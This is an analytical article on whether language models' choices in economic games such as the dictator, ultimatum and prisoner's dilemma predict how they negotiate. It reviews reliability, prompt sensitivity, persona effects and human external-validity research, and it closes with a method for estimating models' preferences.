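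These results alone suggest several predictions about haggling. The larger Claude models should open near an even split, match the other side's concessions and not try to take more at the end, which would leave the counterpart about half of the surplus. Gemini 3 models should cooperate until the deadline and then bargain hard. GPT-5 mini should open with extreme demands but accept almost any gain when responding, so a counterpart who held out and made the last offer could take nearly everything. Small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B should overpay to keep the deal from falling through. Most models should bargain harder for a user than for themselves, and harder against another AI than against a person. Instructions to be selfish should make any of them bargain harder.

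Affonso's battery gives a reason to doubt the ranking that the dilemmas suggest, in which Claude models would concede the most, Gemini 3 models somewhat less and OpenAI's small models the least. The battery includes bargaining games without conversation, such as one in which two players each name the share they want and get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Claude models asked for 32 to 41 percent and OpenAI's newest models asked for more, which fits the ranking. But across all the models that played one another, average demands stayed between 32 and 51 percent whatever the cooperation rate, and Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits.

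## Whether the game results survive rewording and repetition

Studies can reach different conclusions about a model because it behaves differently in different games, or because its score in any one game depends on incidental details such as phrasing. If the score depends on such details, it will be a poor predictor of the model's behavior elsewhere, including in negotiation.

### What noise does to a correlation

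Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. For ranking models, the useful definition is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the models. Suppose models' typical gifts in the dictator game have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the choice of wording adds random error with the same standard deviation. Each variance is 20 squared, or 400, so real differences account for half the variance in scores from a single wording, and the reliability is 0.5.

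Random error widens the spread of the scores but doesn't make two measures vary together any more than before, so it lowers the correlation between them. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the game has a reliability of 0.5 and the negotiation score has a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.44. Even a perfect correlation would be measured as only 0.55. A correlation of 0.44 needs about 20 models to be statistically significant, and most of the studies described so far tested ten or fewer.

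Averaging over ten wordings instead of using one reduces the error variance in the example from 400 to 40. This raises the game's reliability to 0.91 and the observed correlation to about 0.59, assuming the errors are independent. A wording can change how the models rank only if it affects some more than others, so one that makes every model 10 points more generous leaves the ranking intact.

### Asking the same question again

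Larger models usually give similar answers when the same question is repeated. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested four models on the dictator, ultimatum and public-goods games and a game about risk, collecting 100 answers for each decision. GPT-4o gave away 50 of 100 dollars every time as a dictator, and was willing to accept 1 dollar every time as a responder. Averaged over all the decisions, the standard deviation of its answers was 5 percent of the allowed range. The figure was 3 percent for DeepSeek-V3, but two smaller models varied more, with 11 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and 22 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's repeated answers varied almost as much as answers from different people (23 percent).

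Temperature makes little difference either. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025), a Heidelberg University discussion paper, tested 17 open models in a simple ultimatum game at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. On average, a model's rate of fair offers changed by 4 percentage points and its acceptance rate by 5. An uncensored version of Llama 2 changed the most, by 17 and 27 points.

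But repeatable answers don't help rank models if the models all give the same answer. Einwiller and colleagues found that most of the eight models they tested chose an even split most often, whatever the system prompt, amount or currency.

### Changing the words around the game

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight system prompts. One was empty, three were short and neutral, and four came from real products: DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short prompts had little effect, except on Mixtral. DeepSeek's product prompt made several models noticeably more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and so did Grok's. Claude's had no clear effect. The paper reports these results only as plots, without effect sizes, and it lists Llama and DeepSeek among the models that shifted but elsewhere describes them as stable. The finding still matters for predicting how deployed agents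 will behave, because they usually run under long system prompts, while researchers usually test them under short ones.

Some changes in wording altered models' choices even though they added no information. For example, Gemini gave away far more when the sum was written in "BTC" than when it was written in "Bitcoin".

The form of the answer also affects the results. Wang and colleagues first let models name any amount, then made them pick from a list of 21 options. This changed 11 of 20 results (four models, five decisions each) by a statistically significant amount. Some of these changes may have been small, since even a tiny change is significant for a model that always gives the same answer. Some change was also unavoidable, because the list for the ultimatum game went up in steps of 5 dollars, so GPT-4o could no longer name its usual minimum of 1 dollar.

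*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 small open models in several games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. Presenting the same information differently, for example by showing the history as prose instead of a table, significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing what the model was told, for example by giving it a new persona or describing the options in moral terms, did so in 56 of 111.

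Most rewordings that keep the content the same have little effect, but some have a very large one. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both drops exceed the standard deviation between the 12 models, which was 36 points. A researcher who used only one order could easily mistake this effect for a difference in character between models. Affonso randomised both the labels and the order of the options, so order effects can't explain the wide gaps between developers in that study. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story and the persona but never did so at scale.

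Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step had an even larger effect, lowering its cooperation by 99 points. In Affonso's data, switching on extended thinking barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior, so the result for one of these models would not reliably predict the result for the other.

### The same game in different units

Whether a rewording should affect a model's choices is often debatable. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which models played games with identical payoffs, described either as business or as sharing between friends. It reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 changed their play more between the two descriptions than GPT-3.5 did. But people also treat friends and business partners differently, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily unreliable.

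Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a cleaner test because it leaves the incentives unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player to minimise its penalties. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and gave each player a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

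The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points more a model cooperated with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one, at the two smallest scales (where no penalty was above 1) and at the other eight.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation | Persona effect, smallest scales | Persona effect, larger scales |
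|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok has both the lowest and the highest cooperation rate of the five models, at different scales of the same game. Claude's and Qwen's rates vary much less. Averaging over the five models would hide most of this variation, since their rates often move in opposite directions.

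Han and colleagues ran all their experiments in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. We can't attribute the difference to language alone, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe penalties but then include an instruction to maximise a reward.

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, changed the language more cleanly. They paired four older models in an ultimatum game over 100 units and told them to bargain in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi, or gave no instruction and let them use English. First offers averaged 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. Responders accepted 93 percent of proposals in English and 84 percent in Gujarati. Both differences persisted across three rewordings of the language instruction. The same models also haggled over an item as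 buyer and seller, but language made no significant difference to how they split the surplus. Sellers got 36 percent of it in English and about 40 or 41 percent in the other languages. Someone who tested the models only in the ultimatum game would have expected differences between languages that didn't clearly appear in the haggling.

### Personas and the direction of change

If a persona greatly changes a model's choices, the model's score describes the model together with its prompt. The change alone doesn't show that the model is unreliable, because a persona is an instruction the model is supposed to follow.

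Wang and colleagues assigned language models 14 personas and found significant changes in 36 percent of comparisons. Occupations, which came with a list of work tasks, led to changes more often (48 percent) than traits such as age or gender (26 percent). Changes were also more common for ultimatum responders (52 percent) than in the public-goods game (12.5 percent).

Ferraz and colleagues had language models play a proposer who had 40 euros and could offer either 20 or 8. The prompt assigned one of five levels of a trait called the Dark Factor, a general tendency to put one's own gain above other people's welfare. The lowest level described the model as rarely harming others, and the highest as "ruthlessly" pursuing its own interests. The share of fair offers fell from 91 percent at the lowest level to 17 percent at the highest. For each standard deviation increase in the trait, the odds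 of a fair offer fell by 78 percent (an odds ratio of 0.216). Among about 2,000 human proposers who had filled in a questionnaire on the same trait, the odds fell by 49 percent (0.510). The steeper fall for models isn't surprising, since only they were given a description of how to behave.

Ferraz and colleagues call these patterns "prompt-driven regularities" and don't take them as evidence of real motives. The more useful result for prediction is that fair offers fell as the trait increased in all 17 models, though in some only slightly. This supports the idea that a game can at least show the direction of an instruction's effect. But the same personas had no consistent effect on responders. Acceptance of the 8-euro offer rose from 69 percent at the lowest level to 92 percent in the middle, then fell to 75 percent at the top. Negotiators both make and answer offers, so an instruction that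 leads a model to make tougher offers may not make it more reluctant to accept them.

Han and colleagues' persona results are a stronger reason for caution. At the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Grok and Qwen did so at every scale. In a story about a police interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect might be one who confesses, which is normally the uncooperative move in this game. That might explain some of the reversal, but not why Claude and Gemini switch direction when the numbers get bigger. An instruction tested at one scale could have the opposite effect at another.

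### Games that the models have read about

Language models' training text contains a great deal about these games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks used named games whose solutions appear thousands of times in that text, so it trains and tests models on freshly generated payoffs. Models sometimes mention the literature in their reasoning, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it cited human rejections in the ultimatum game. A model that recalls the literature might copy the selfish textbook solution or the published human average, and either could differ from how it behaves in an unfamiliar negotiation.

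To keep a model from recognizing the game, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends disguising it as a neutral choice, such as yellow or blue, with no mention of a dilemma. But if the disguised game gives the same result as the original, the model may have recognized it anyway. Changing the payoffs is more informative, because an answer remembered from the original game would then be wrong.

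Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing, and should therefore reject anything below 40. He showed every model the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold for accepting offers correctly. It was also the only one trained to reason. Two others moved their thresholds in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and two moved them in the wrong direction.

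Qwen3-32B looks most like a model relying on memory. It had no clear threshold for accepting offers in the ordinary game. In the altered game, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly where people set their threshold in the ordinary game. In a repeated dilemma altered so that cooperating always earned more, it cooperated throughout the first nine rounds and then defected in 32 percent of final rounds, as if defecting still earned more.

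Other failures look more like inattention than memory. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they recognised the games, and their answers predicted none of their behaviour. The models are also small and mostly ran without extended reasoning. The one reasoning model succeeded, which suggests that larger models could do better.

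*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models do reason in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Its evidence is that the models faced opponents and situations too new to be in their training data, played in distinct styles, and wrote explanations that adapted to the opponent. The new opponents are the strongest part of this evidence. Distinct styles could come from different training, and written explanations are weak evidence, as Araujo and Uhlig warn.

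### Knowing the game and knowing that it is a test

A model can recognise a textbook game or suspect that it is being tested, and either can happen without the other. Knowledge of game theory could make its choices more selfish, whereas a belief that someone is judging its character could make them more generous. Disguising the game may make it harder to recognise but also make the model more likely to suspect a test, since a bare choice between yellow and blue for points looks like an experiment.

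Bin Tareaf's question about recognition concerns only the game, not whether the model suspects a test. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) compare what they call blinded and unblinded prompts, but both mention a behavioural experiment, so the comparison doesn't isolate awareness of a test either. Under the blinded prompt, the model chooses as a participant, and under the unblinded one, it predicts what a participant would choose. To measure the effect of suspecting a test, an experimenter would have to keep the game the same and change only how real its consequences seem.

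### When the model matters more than the wording

Saponara and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that game behaviour can be stable. They used the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Whoever ends the game takes three quarters of the pot, so the first player can take 30 points at once or pass and hope for 90 two turns later. If the other player stops in between, the first player gets only 20. If both players pass all six times, they split the pot evenly in one version and get nothing in the other. A purely selfish player who reasons backwards from the end stops immediately in both versions.

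The researchers measured how likely each of eight models was to stop at each turn. This likelihood varied more between models than between the two prompts or the two endings, and minor rewordings made little difference. GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemma 4 31B stopped at nearly every opportunity. GPT-5.1 always passed when the game had a fair ending, while its successor GPT-5.4 always stopped from the third turn on.

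But some of this stability may just be insensitivity. The ending affected what people did but left most of the models' choices unchanged. Three of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, also passed a comprehension test less than 23 percent of the time.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports similar stability in public-goods games. When the researchers changed the multiplier, the starting sums and the rules for punishment, o1-mini kept free-riding and Llama 3.3 70B stayed largely cooperative. Yet Llama 3.3 70B is among the least cooperative models in Affonso's dilemmas, so a model that behaves consistently across many variations of one experiment may behave differently in another.

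The models Saponara and colleagues tested were less stable on a standard questionnaire of social preferences, which asks for six choices between ways of dividing points. Reversing the order of the options shifted several scores, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choices instead of making its own. The scores showed no relation to how the models played the centipede game. With only eight models and such unstable scores, there may be no link, or the data may be too noisy to show one.

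## How well the games predict what people do

A model could give the same answers in a game every time and still negotiate in a way those answers don't predict. Economists have studied the same problem in people for more than two decades by comparing how generous they are in the games with how they behave elsewhere. On average, generosity in the games only weakly predicts behavior elsewhere, though some versions of a game predict it much better than others.

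Researchers expect behaviour in the ultimatum game to relate to negotiation. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, used a language model to find the real-world settings that 433 economics papers linked to their games. Among the papers that named any setting, 35 percent of those on the ultimatum game named negotiation, compared with 7 percent for the dictator game and 3 percent each for the trust and public-goods games. In a survey of 89 people on a mailing list for experimental economists, negotiation came third out of 22 settings that the games might relate to. But the best-known tests of these expectations used donations and small favours, so they provide only indirect evidence about negotiation.

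### Why laboratory generosity may not carry over

The most influential argument for caution comes from Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* They write the utility of an action a as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, and M is its moral cost or benefit. Both depend on the stakes, v. M also depends on n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and on s, how closely other people are watching. A person with fixed tastes will therefore still give different amounts in two places if the norms, the audience or the stakes differ. The formula also predicts that people will be more generous under closer scrutiny and usually less generous when the stakes are higher.

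Laboratories involve a lot of scrutiny. In one dictator experiment that Levitt and List describe, 22 of 48 people gave away at least 3 of their 10 dollars under normal conditions. When the experimenter could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. (Later experiments by other researchers cast some doubt on this result.)

List recruited experienced sports-card dealers for a laboratory game in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods. The dealers didn't have to reward generous offers, but they did, whether the goods were abstract or real baseball cards. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show who didn't know they were being studied. There, dealers gave better cards for higher offers only when the buyer could have the quality checked and might come back. The dealers' apparent fairness in the laboratory was a poor guide to how they would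 treat a stranger who couldn't judge a card.

The available actions also affect what people choose, as List (2007) showed in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. Both players received 5 dollars and the dictator received another 5. In the ordinary version, the dictator could give away any part of the extra money. A second version also let the dictator take 1 dollar from the other player, and a third let the dictator take up to 5 dollars. The fourth version was the same as the third, except that both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

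| Version | Dictators | Share who gave anything | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't produce this pattern. A dictator who gives g dollars keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 5 − 2g, so

U = (10 − g) − β(5 − 2g) = 10 − 5β + (2β − 1)g

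With a β of 0.6, utility rises with g until the two players have equal amounts, so this dictator gives 2.50 whether or not taking is allowed. With a β of 0.3, the dictator gives nothing in the first version and takes as much as possible in the others. The option to take should therefore affect only people who would give nothing without it. But about half of the expected givers didn't give when dictators could take one dollar, and most of the rest didn't give when dictators could take five.

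List suggests that people infer from the options which norm applies. Giving nothing is the meanest choice when a dictator can only give or not give, but it looks restrained when the dictator can also take. People in the earned-money version seem to have followed yet another norm, since 66 percent neither gave nor took. The baseline group was small, but the drop is far too large to be chance, and List notes that an earlier experiment by Bardsley found much the same.

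Haggling is more like the versions of the dictator game in which players can also take money. A price can move in either direction, and a buyer who accepts the asking price has no reason to feel stingy for not offering more. A gift in the standard game may mainly show how someone responds to being asked to share, and negotiators are rarely asked to do that.

### The same people in the laboratory and outside it

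Average giving can change between two settings even when the ranking of who gives more stays the same, so a better test is to follow the same people in both. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, did this with 363 volunteers at the London School of Economics.

The volunteers came in on three days of the same week. On the first day they filled in a questionnaire about how often they had done things like giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day they played seven one-shot games for real money: two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and one public-goods game. On the third day they did an unrelated task and left with 30 pounds in notes and coins. Outside, each met one of five staged situations, in which a research assistant asked for help carrying boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected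 money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

People were fairly consistent within the games. Of the 48 reported correlations between game decisions, 32 were statistically significant. But of 48 correlations between a game decision and behaviour outside the games, only one was significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The questionnaire predicted that behaviour little better, with no correlation above 0.2.

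Each separate comparison had little statistical power. Between 44 and 73 people faced each situation, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Only about six people refused to carry the boxes, which left little variation to predict. The pooled data from the three donation requests are more informative because they cover 180 people. With that many people, a correlation of about 0.15 would be significant if everyone had made the game decision in question, but none of the games had a significant correlation there either. These tests could have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

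Earlier studies had mixed results. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez note that most compared one game with one outside behaviour, and that journals prefer positive findings, so some of the reported links may be due to chance. When they published their experiment (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019), they added a meta-analysis of this literature. In it, 39.7 percent of the correlations were significant and the average correlation was 0.14, according to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023).

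A correlation of 0.14 means that the game accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the outside behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more generous of two randomly chosen people in the game is also the more generous one outside about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A correlation this small needs a sample of nearly 200 people to be statistically significant. A study of ten or twenty language models would have almost no chance of detecting it.

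The correlations may be weak partly because studies measure the behaviour outside the game only once. Whether somebody puts a pound in a bucket depends on their mood, how rushed they are and the assistant's manner, and this noise lowers the correlation, just as the wording of a prompt does. Wang and Navarro-Martinez say that the games correlate fairly well with measures that combine many behaviours. It would then be fairer to compare a game score with a negotiator's average over many deals, because any single deal depends too much on chance.

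### Making the game resemble what it should predict

Wang and Navarro-Martinez also tried to improve the game itself. In three experiments at a university in Barcelona, about 100 people each played versions of the dictator game that came progressively closer to a real donation. The first was the standard game with another student. The second replaced the student with a medical charity, the third had people earn the money first, and the fourth had an assistant with a bucket ask for the donation in person. Days later, the same people returned for a second session and collected 15 euros for taking part in both. On their way out through a square, they met somebody collecting for a different charity. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering opportunities.

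The table gives the correlation between each version and the two later behaviours. The paper's reported differences imply the two donation figures marked "about".

| Version of the dictator game | Donation in the square | Interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with another student | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Charity as recipient | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Charity, earned money | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
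| Charity, earned money, asked in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate human behaviours. Most of the improvement in prediction came from having participants earn the money, at least once the recipient was a charity. The further gain from asking in person was too small to distinguish from chance. Standard personality and empathy questionnaires predicted donations no better than the ordinary game did, and none of their correlations with donations exceeded 0.13.

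The last game predicted donations better, but its task was almost identical to the donation request, down to the wording, and it did not predict volunteering. Donating and volunteering were unrelated to each other, with a correlation of 0.02 across 366 people, although both seem to be signs of a generous person. Even a test that predicted donations perfectly would therefore have been almost no help in predicting who clicked on a volunteering link.

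The equivalent for negotiation would be a game with a product, a reservation price, an employer and a counterpart who argues back. It would probably predict well, but it would also be a short negotiation, so it would offer less of the saving in work that made the games attractive.

### Evidence for a cooperative personality

The strongest evidence that the games measure a lasting trait comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is general and temporally stable*. They collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in the others, and decisions made an average of 124 days apart were as strongly correlated as decisions made at the same time. People who cooperated in the games also tended to describe themselves as cooperative and to help in a task where helping took real effort.

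Later studies mostly found the same. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports that cooperation was stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* tested each participant in ten situations, involving generosity, trust, free-riding and the division of labour, among other things, and found that people behaved fairly consistently across them.

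This is compatible with the London experiment, where volunteers were also consistent across games but their choices didn't predict whether they would lend a phone. Besides cooperation, the games share a screen, an anonymous partner, small sums and the feeling of being in an experiment. People who have a characteristic response to that situation will look consistent until it changes. The correlations with self-description and effort suggest that there is also a more general tendency, but it may be too weak to predict any particular act.

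The same research gives a more specific reason to doubt that cooperativeness predicts bargaining. Peysakhovich and colleagues found that cooperation was unrelated to willingness to pay to punish people who break norms. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* also found that separate preferences for cooperation and punishment captured people's choices across a large set of games. A responder who rejects a low ultimatum offer pays to punish the proposer, and a negotiator who walks away from an insulting price does something similar. A person's contributions to a common pot may therefore be a poor guide to the worst deal that person would accept. Affonso similarly found that language models' cooperation rates were unrelated to how much they demanded.

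### When caring about the other side helps

Research on negotiation has its own measure of generosity, called social motive. A negotiator with an egoistic motive cares only about their own result, while one with a prosocial motive also wants the other side to do well. The motive can come from a person's character or from an experimenter's instructions and payments. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined 28 studies of its effects. Prosocial negotiators argued less, solved more problems together and reached higher joint outcomes (the total gain to both sides) than egoistic ones. But this held only when their resistance to yielding, meaning their unwillingness to make concessions, was high or could not be determined from the study.

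For example, suppose a supplier and a shop are negotiating a delivery date and payment terms. Winning on the date is worth 60 to the shop and 20 to the supplier, and winning on payment is worth 20 to the shop and 60 to the supplier. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 40, for a total of 80. If the supplier gives in on both, the total is still 80, but the shop gets all of it. If each wins the issue it cares about more, each gets 60, for a total of 120.

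Two kind negotiators who give way easily may quickly agree on the halfway deal and never find the better one. Kind negotiators who refuse to settle for 40 have to keep looking, and because they care about each other, they are more likely to look for a trade than to make threats. Two egoists might be just as stubborn but hide their priorities.

Dictator games measure something close to concern for the other side, but not resistance to yielding. So even if a generous dictator is a prosocial negotiator, we can't tell from the gift alone whether that generosity will produce a better deal for both sides or just a bad deal for the giver. The finding is also about the total gain, whereas a dictator's gift is about how the gain is divided. When people haggle only over price, there is no hidden trade for a prosocial negotiator to find.

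### Adding talk and private information

Players in ordinary ultimatum games don't talk, and letting them talk changes how they play. *Bargaining Experiments* (Roth, 1995) describes an experiment in which some pairs talked face to face before the proposer made an offer. Among these pairs, offers were closer to an even split and disagreements were much rarer. The same happened when players could chat but not discuss the game, so contact with the other person, rather than arguments about money, must have caused much of the effect.

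In *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, Xiao and Houser (2005) let some responders write to the proposer while deciding whether to accept an offer. These responders rejected very unequal offers less often than those who could not write, apparently because they could express anger without giving up the money. A responder's rejections in a game without messages therefore partly reflect the lack of any other way to complain, and that responder might accept the same terms in a conversation.

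Conversation can also help two people find a deal when neither knows what the other would accept. In *How communication improves efficiency in bargaining games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) had buyers and sellers submit bids, with each knowing only their own valuation. Pairs who could talk or write to each other beforehand missed fewer profitable trades than pairs who could not, even though their messages were not binding and some people lied.

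Private information changes results even when bargainers exchange no words. In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019), pairs bargained over a sum between 1 and 6 dollars that only one player knew. Both moved a cursor along a scale to propose how much the uninformed player should get. If their positions didn't match when time ran out, both got nothing.

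An informed player with 6 dollars to share can act as if there were only 2. If the uninformed player always accepted low offers, the informed player would always make them, so the uninformed player has to refuse some. These refusals fall mostly on pairs that really do have little to share. Theory therefore predicts that deals will fail more often when the sum is small, and they did. Pairs that agreed usually split a small sum evenly, but when the sum was large, many uninformed players got well under half, so the same population looked fair or unfair depending on how much money the informed player could hide.

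Camerer and colleagues also used machine learning to predict which pairs would fail to agree. The players' early moves predicted failure about as well as the size of the sum did, and the two together predicted it better than either alone. The opening moves of a negotiation may be more useful than a separate test of character for forecasting whether it will end in a deal.

### Which of these explanations could apply to a language model

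Some explanations for why games predict people's behaviour only weakly don't apply to language models, which have no life outside the experiment. Levitt and List expect people to become more selfish as the money becomes more important to them, but a language model doesn't get richer or poorer. Larger sums did make several models less generous in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, though the cause must be the number in the prompt and whatever the model has learned to associate with it. In one field experiment that Levitt and List cite, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder for the first few hours and then went back to normal. Fatigue or fading enthusiasm can't affect a model in a fresh session, although a long negotiation may still change its behaviour in other ways.

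Self-selection is also mostly absent with language models, because researchers can put any model they have access to through both tasks. People who volunteer for experiments may be unusually keen to please, and some of the dealers who turned down List's laboratory study seemed less fair at the card show, though there were too few of them to be sure. The nearest equivalent to turning down a study is a model refusing to play, as some did in the study by Einwiller and colleagues.

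People's choices in a game depend partly on the norms they associate with it. Levitt and List describe a prisoner's dilemma in which people's cooperation depended heavily on whether the experimenter called it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. They also cite a study of 15 small-scale societies, in which the Orma of Kenya recognised the public-goods game as similar to their custom of collecting money for roads and schools, and gave generously. A model trained on human writing could learn the same associations. It could then give away half of a windfall and still bargain hard over a used car, because the texts it learned from describe people doing both.

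Roles could matter even more for models than for people. Levitt and List suggest that people with strong social preferences avoid financial markets and hire agents without such preferences to trade for them. With a model, changing a sentence in the prompt may be enough to get the same effect. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was far less generous with a user's 10 dollars than with its own. Beliefs about the other side's reservation price can also keep game choices from predicting how any negotiator bargains, whether or not it has real preferences.

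The effect of being watched is harder to classify. A model has no reputation to protect among the laboratory staff, but if it suspects it is being tested, it could change its behavior much as people do under scrutiny.

The human correlations also don't set an upper limit for models. An experimenter can run a model through the same negotiation many times without it remembering earlier runs, which wasn't possible with the London volunteers who walked past the bucket. Averaging the runs removes most of the chance variation, so any weak link that remained would have to come from real differences between the game and the negotiation.

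## Experiments that put the same model through two kinds of task

Several groups have now tested the same language models on two kinds of task, much as the London researchers did with their volunteers. In most of these experiments, how much a model gives in one task poorly predicts how much it gives in the other, although a strong instruction usually shifts its behavior in the same direction in both. It is harder to tell whether models rank in the same order on both tasks, because most of the studies tested only three or four models.

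### Fifteen elicitation tasks and three dilemmas

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) made the most thorough comparison in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download.

Each model completed fifteen elicitation tasks, which took 220 decisions in total. Ten tasks came from earlier research on people and five were new. In one task, the model chose 39 times between two ways of dividing tokens with a passive stranger. In others, it picked one of nine possible splits, or decided whether to keep tokens or give them up, either to support an environmental charity or to take European carbon permits off the market.

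The same models also played three dilemmas with a partner, each lasting one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. The first dilemma was a two-player public-goods game. In the second, the players risked losing some or all of the tokens they had kept that round if together they contributed less than a threshold. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that regrew slowly and could collapse. Choices in all three also changed an environmental score, which the players saw but couldn't spend.

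Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios for each dilemma by varying the number of rounds, the payoffs, the environmental stakes and the partner. The partner was a script that might always contribute the same amount, copy the model's last move, or punish a low contribution for one round. The prompt included the partner's rule, so the model didn't have to guess how the partner would act. This removes the source of error in the haggling example, where the imaginary buyers were wrong about the seller's cost.

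### Working back from choices to preferences

Contributions alone don't show whether a model is selfish or generous. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the model's last move. Contributing a token loses the model 0.4 tokens now but brings in 0.8 next round. A selfish model that looks ahead will therefore contribute everything until the last round, just as a generous model would, and then nothing. A selfish model that considers only the current round will never contribute.

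Abels and colleagues deal with this by estimating preferences and planning errors together. They assume that a model values an outcome according to

U = w × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × (gap between the payoffs) + e × environmental score

The weights w, q and e say how much the model cares about money, inequality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The number a, which they call altruism, is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's money. At 0 the model cares only about its own payoff, and at 0.5 a token is worth the same in either player's hands. A negative q means that the model likes inequality. (If a and e are 0, this is Fehr and Schmidt's formula for someone who minds being ahead exactly as much as being behind.)

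The value of an action is the change in U that it causes this round, plus the value of the best play afterwards, which the model may discount. Better actions are more likely but not certain:

probability of an action ∝ exp(λ × value of the action)

A higher λ means more consistent choices. If one of two actions is worth 0.2 more than the other, the model picks the better one 73 percent of the time when λ is 5 and 98 percent of the time when λ is 20.

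Three more numbers allow for other departures from perfect planning. The model may consider only the current round in a fraction ω of its decisions, choose at random in a fraction ε, and lean towards or away from repeating its last move. The full rule is

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(looking ahead) + ω × P(current round only)] + ε / 11

where 11 is the number of possible actions, and both probabilities in the brackets include the leaning towards or away from repetition.

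To fit the rule, a computer tries many combinations of preferences and errors and gives more weight to those that make the observed choices likely. If the model made a contribution that had a 30 percent chance under a given combination, that decision multiplies the combination's score by 0.3. The starting scores slightly favor combinations in which the model plans well. The result is a range of plausible values for each number, and the reported estimates are medians. For the elicitation tasks, Abels and colleagues use the same formula for U but need only λ and ε, because a one-off choice has no later rounds.

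The method can't always separate preferences from errors. A low contribution could come from selfishness, short-sightedness or heavy discounting, and several mixtures of these may fit the data about equally well. But the full model, which estimates both preferences and errors, predicted choices in held-out scenarios better than versions that fixed the preferences in advance or assumed near-perfect play.

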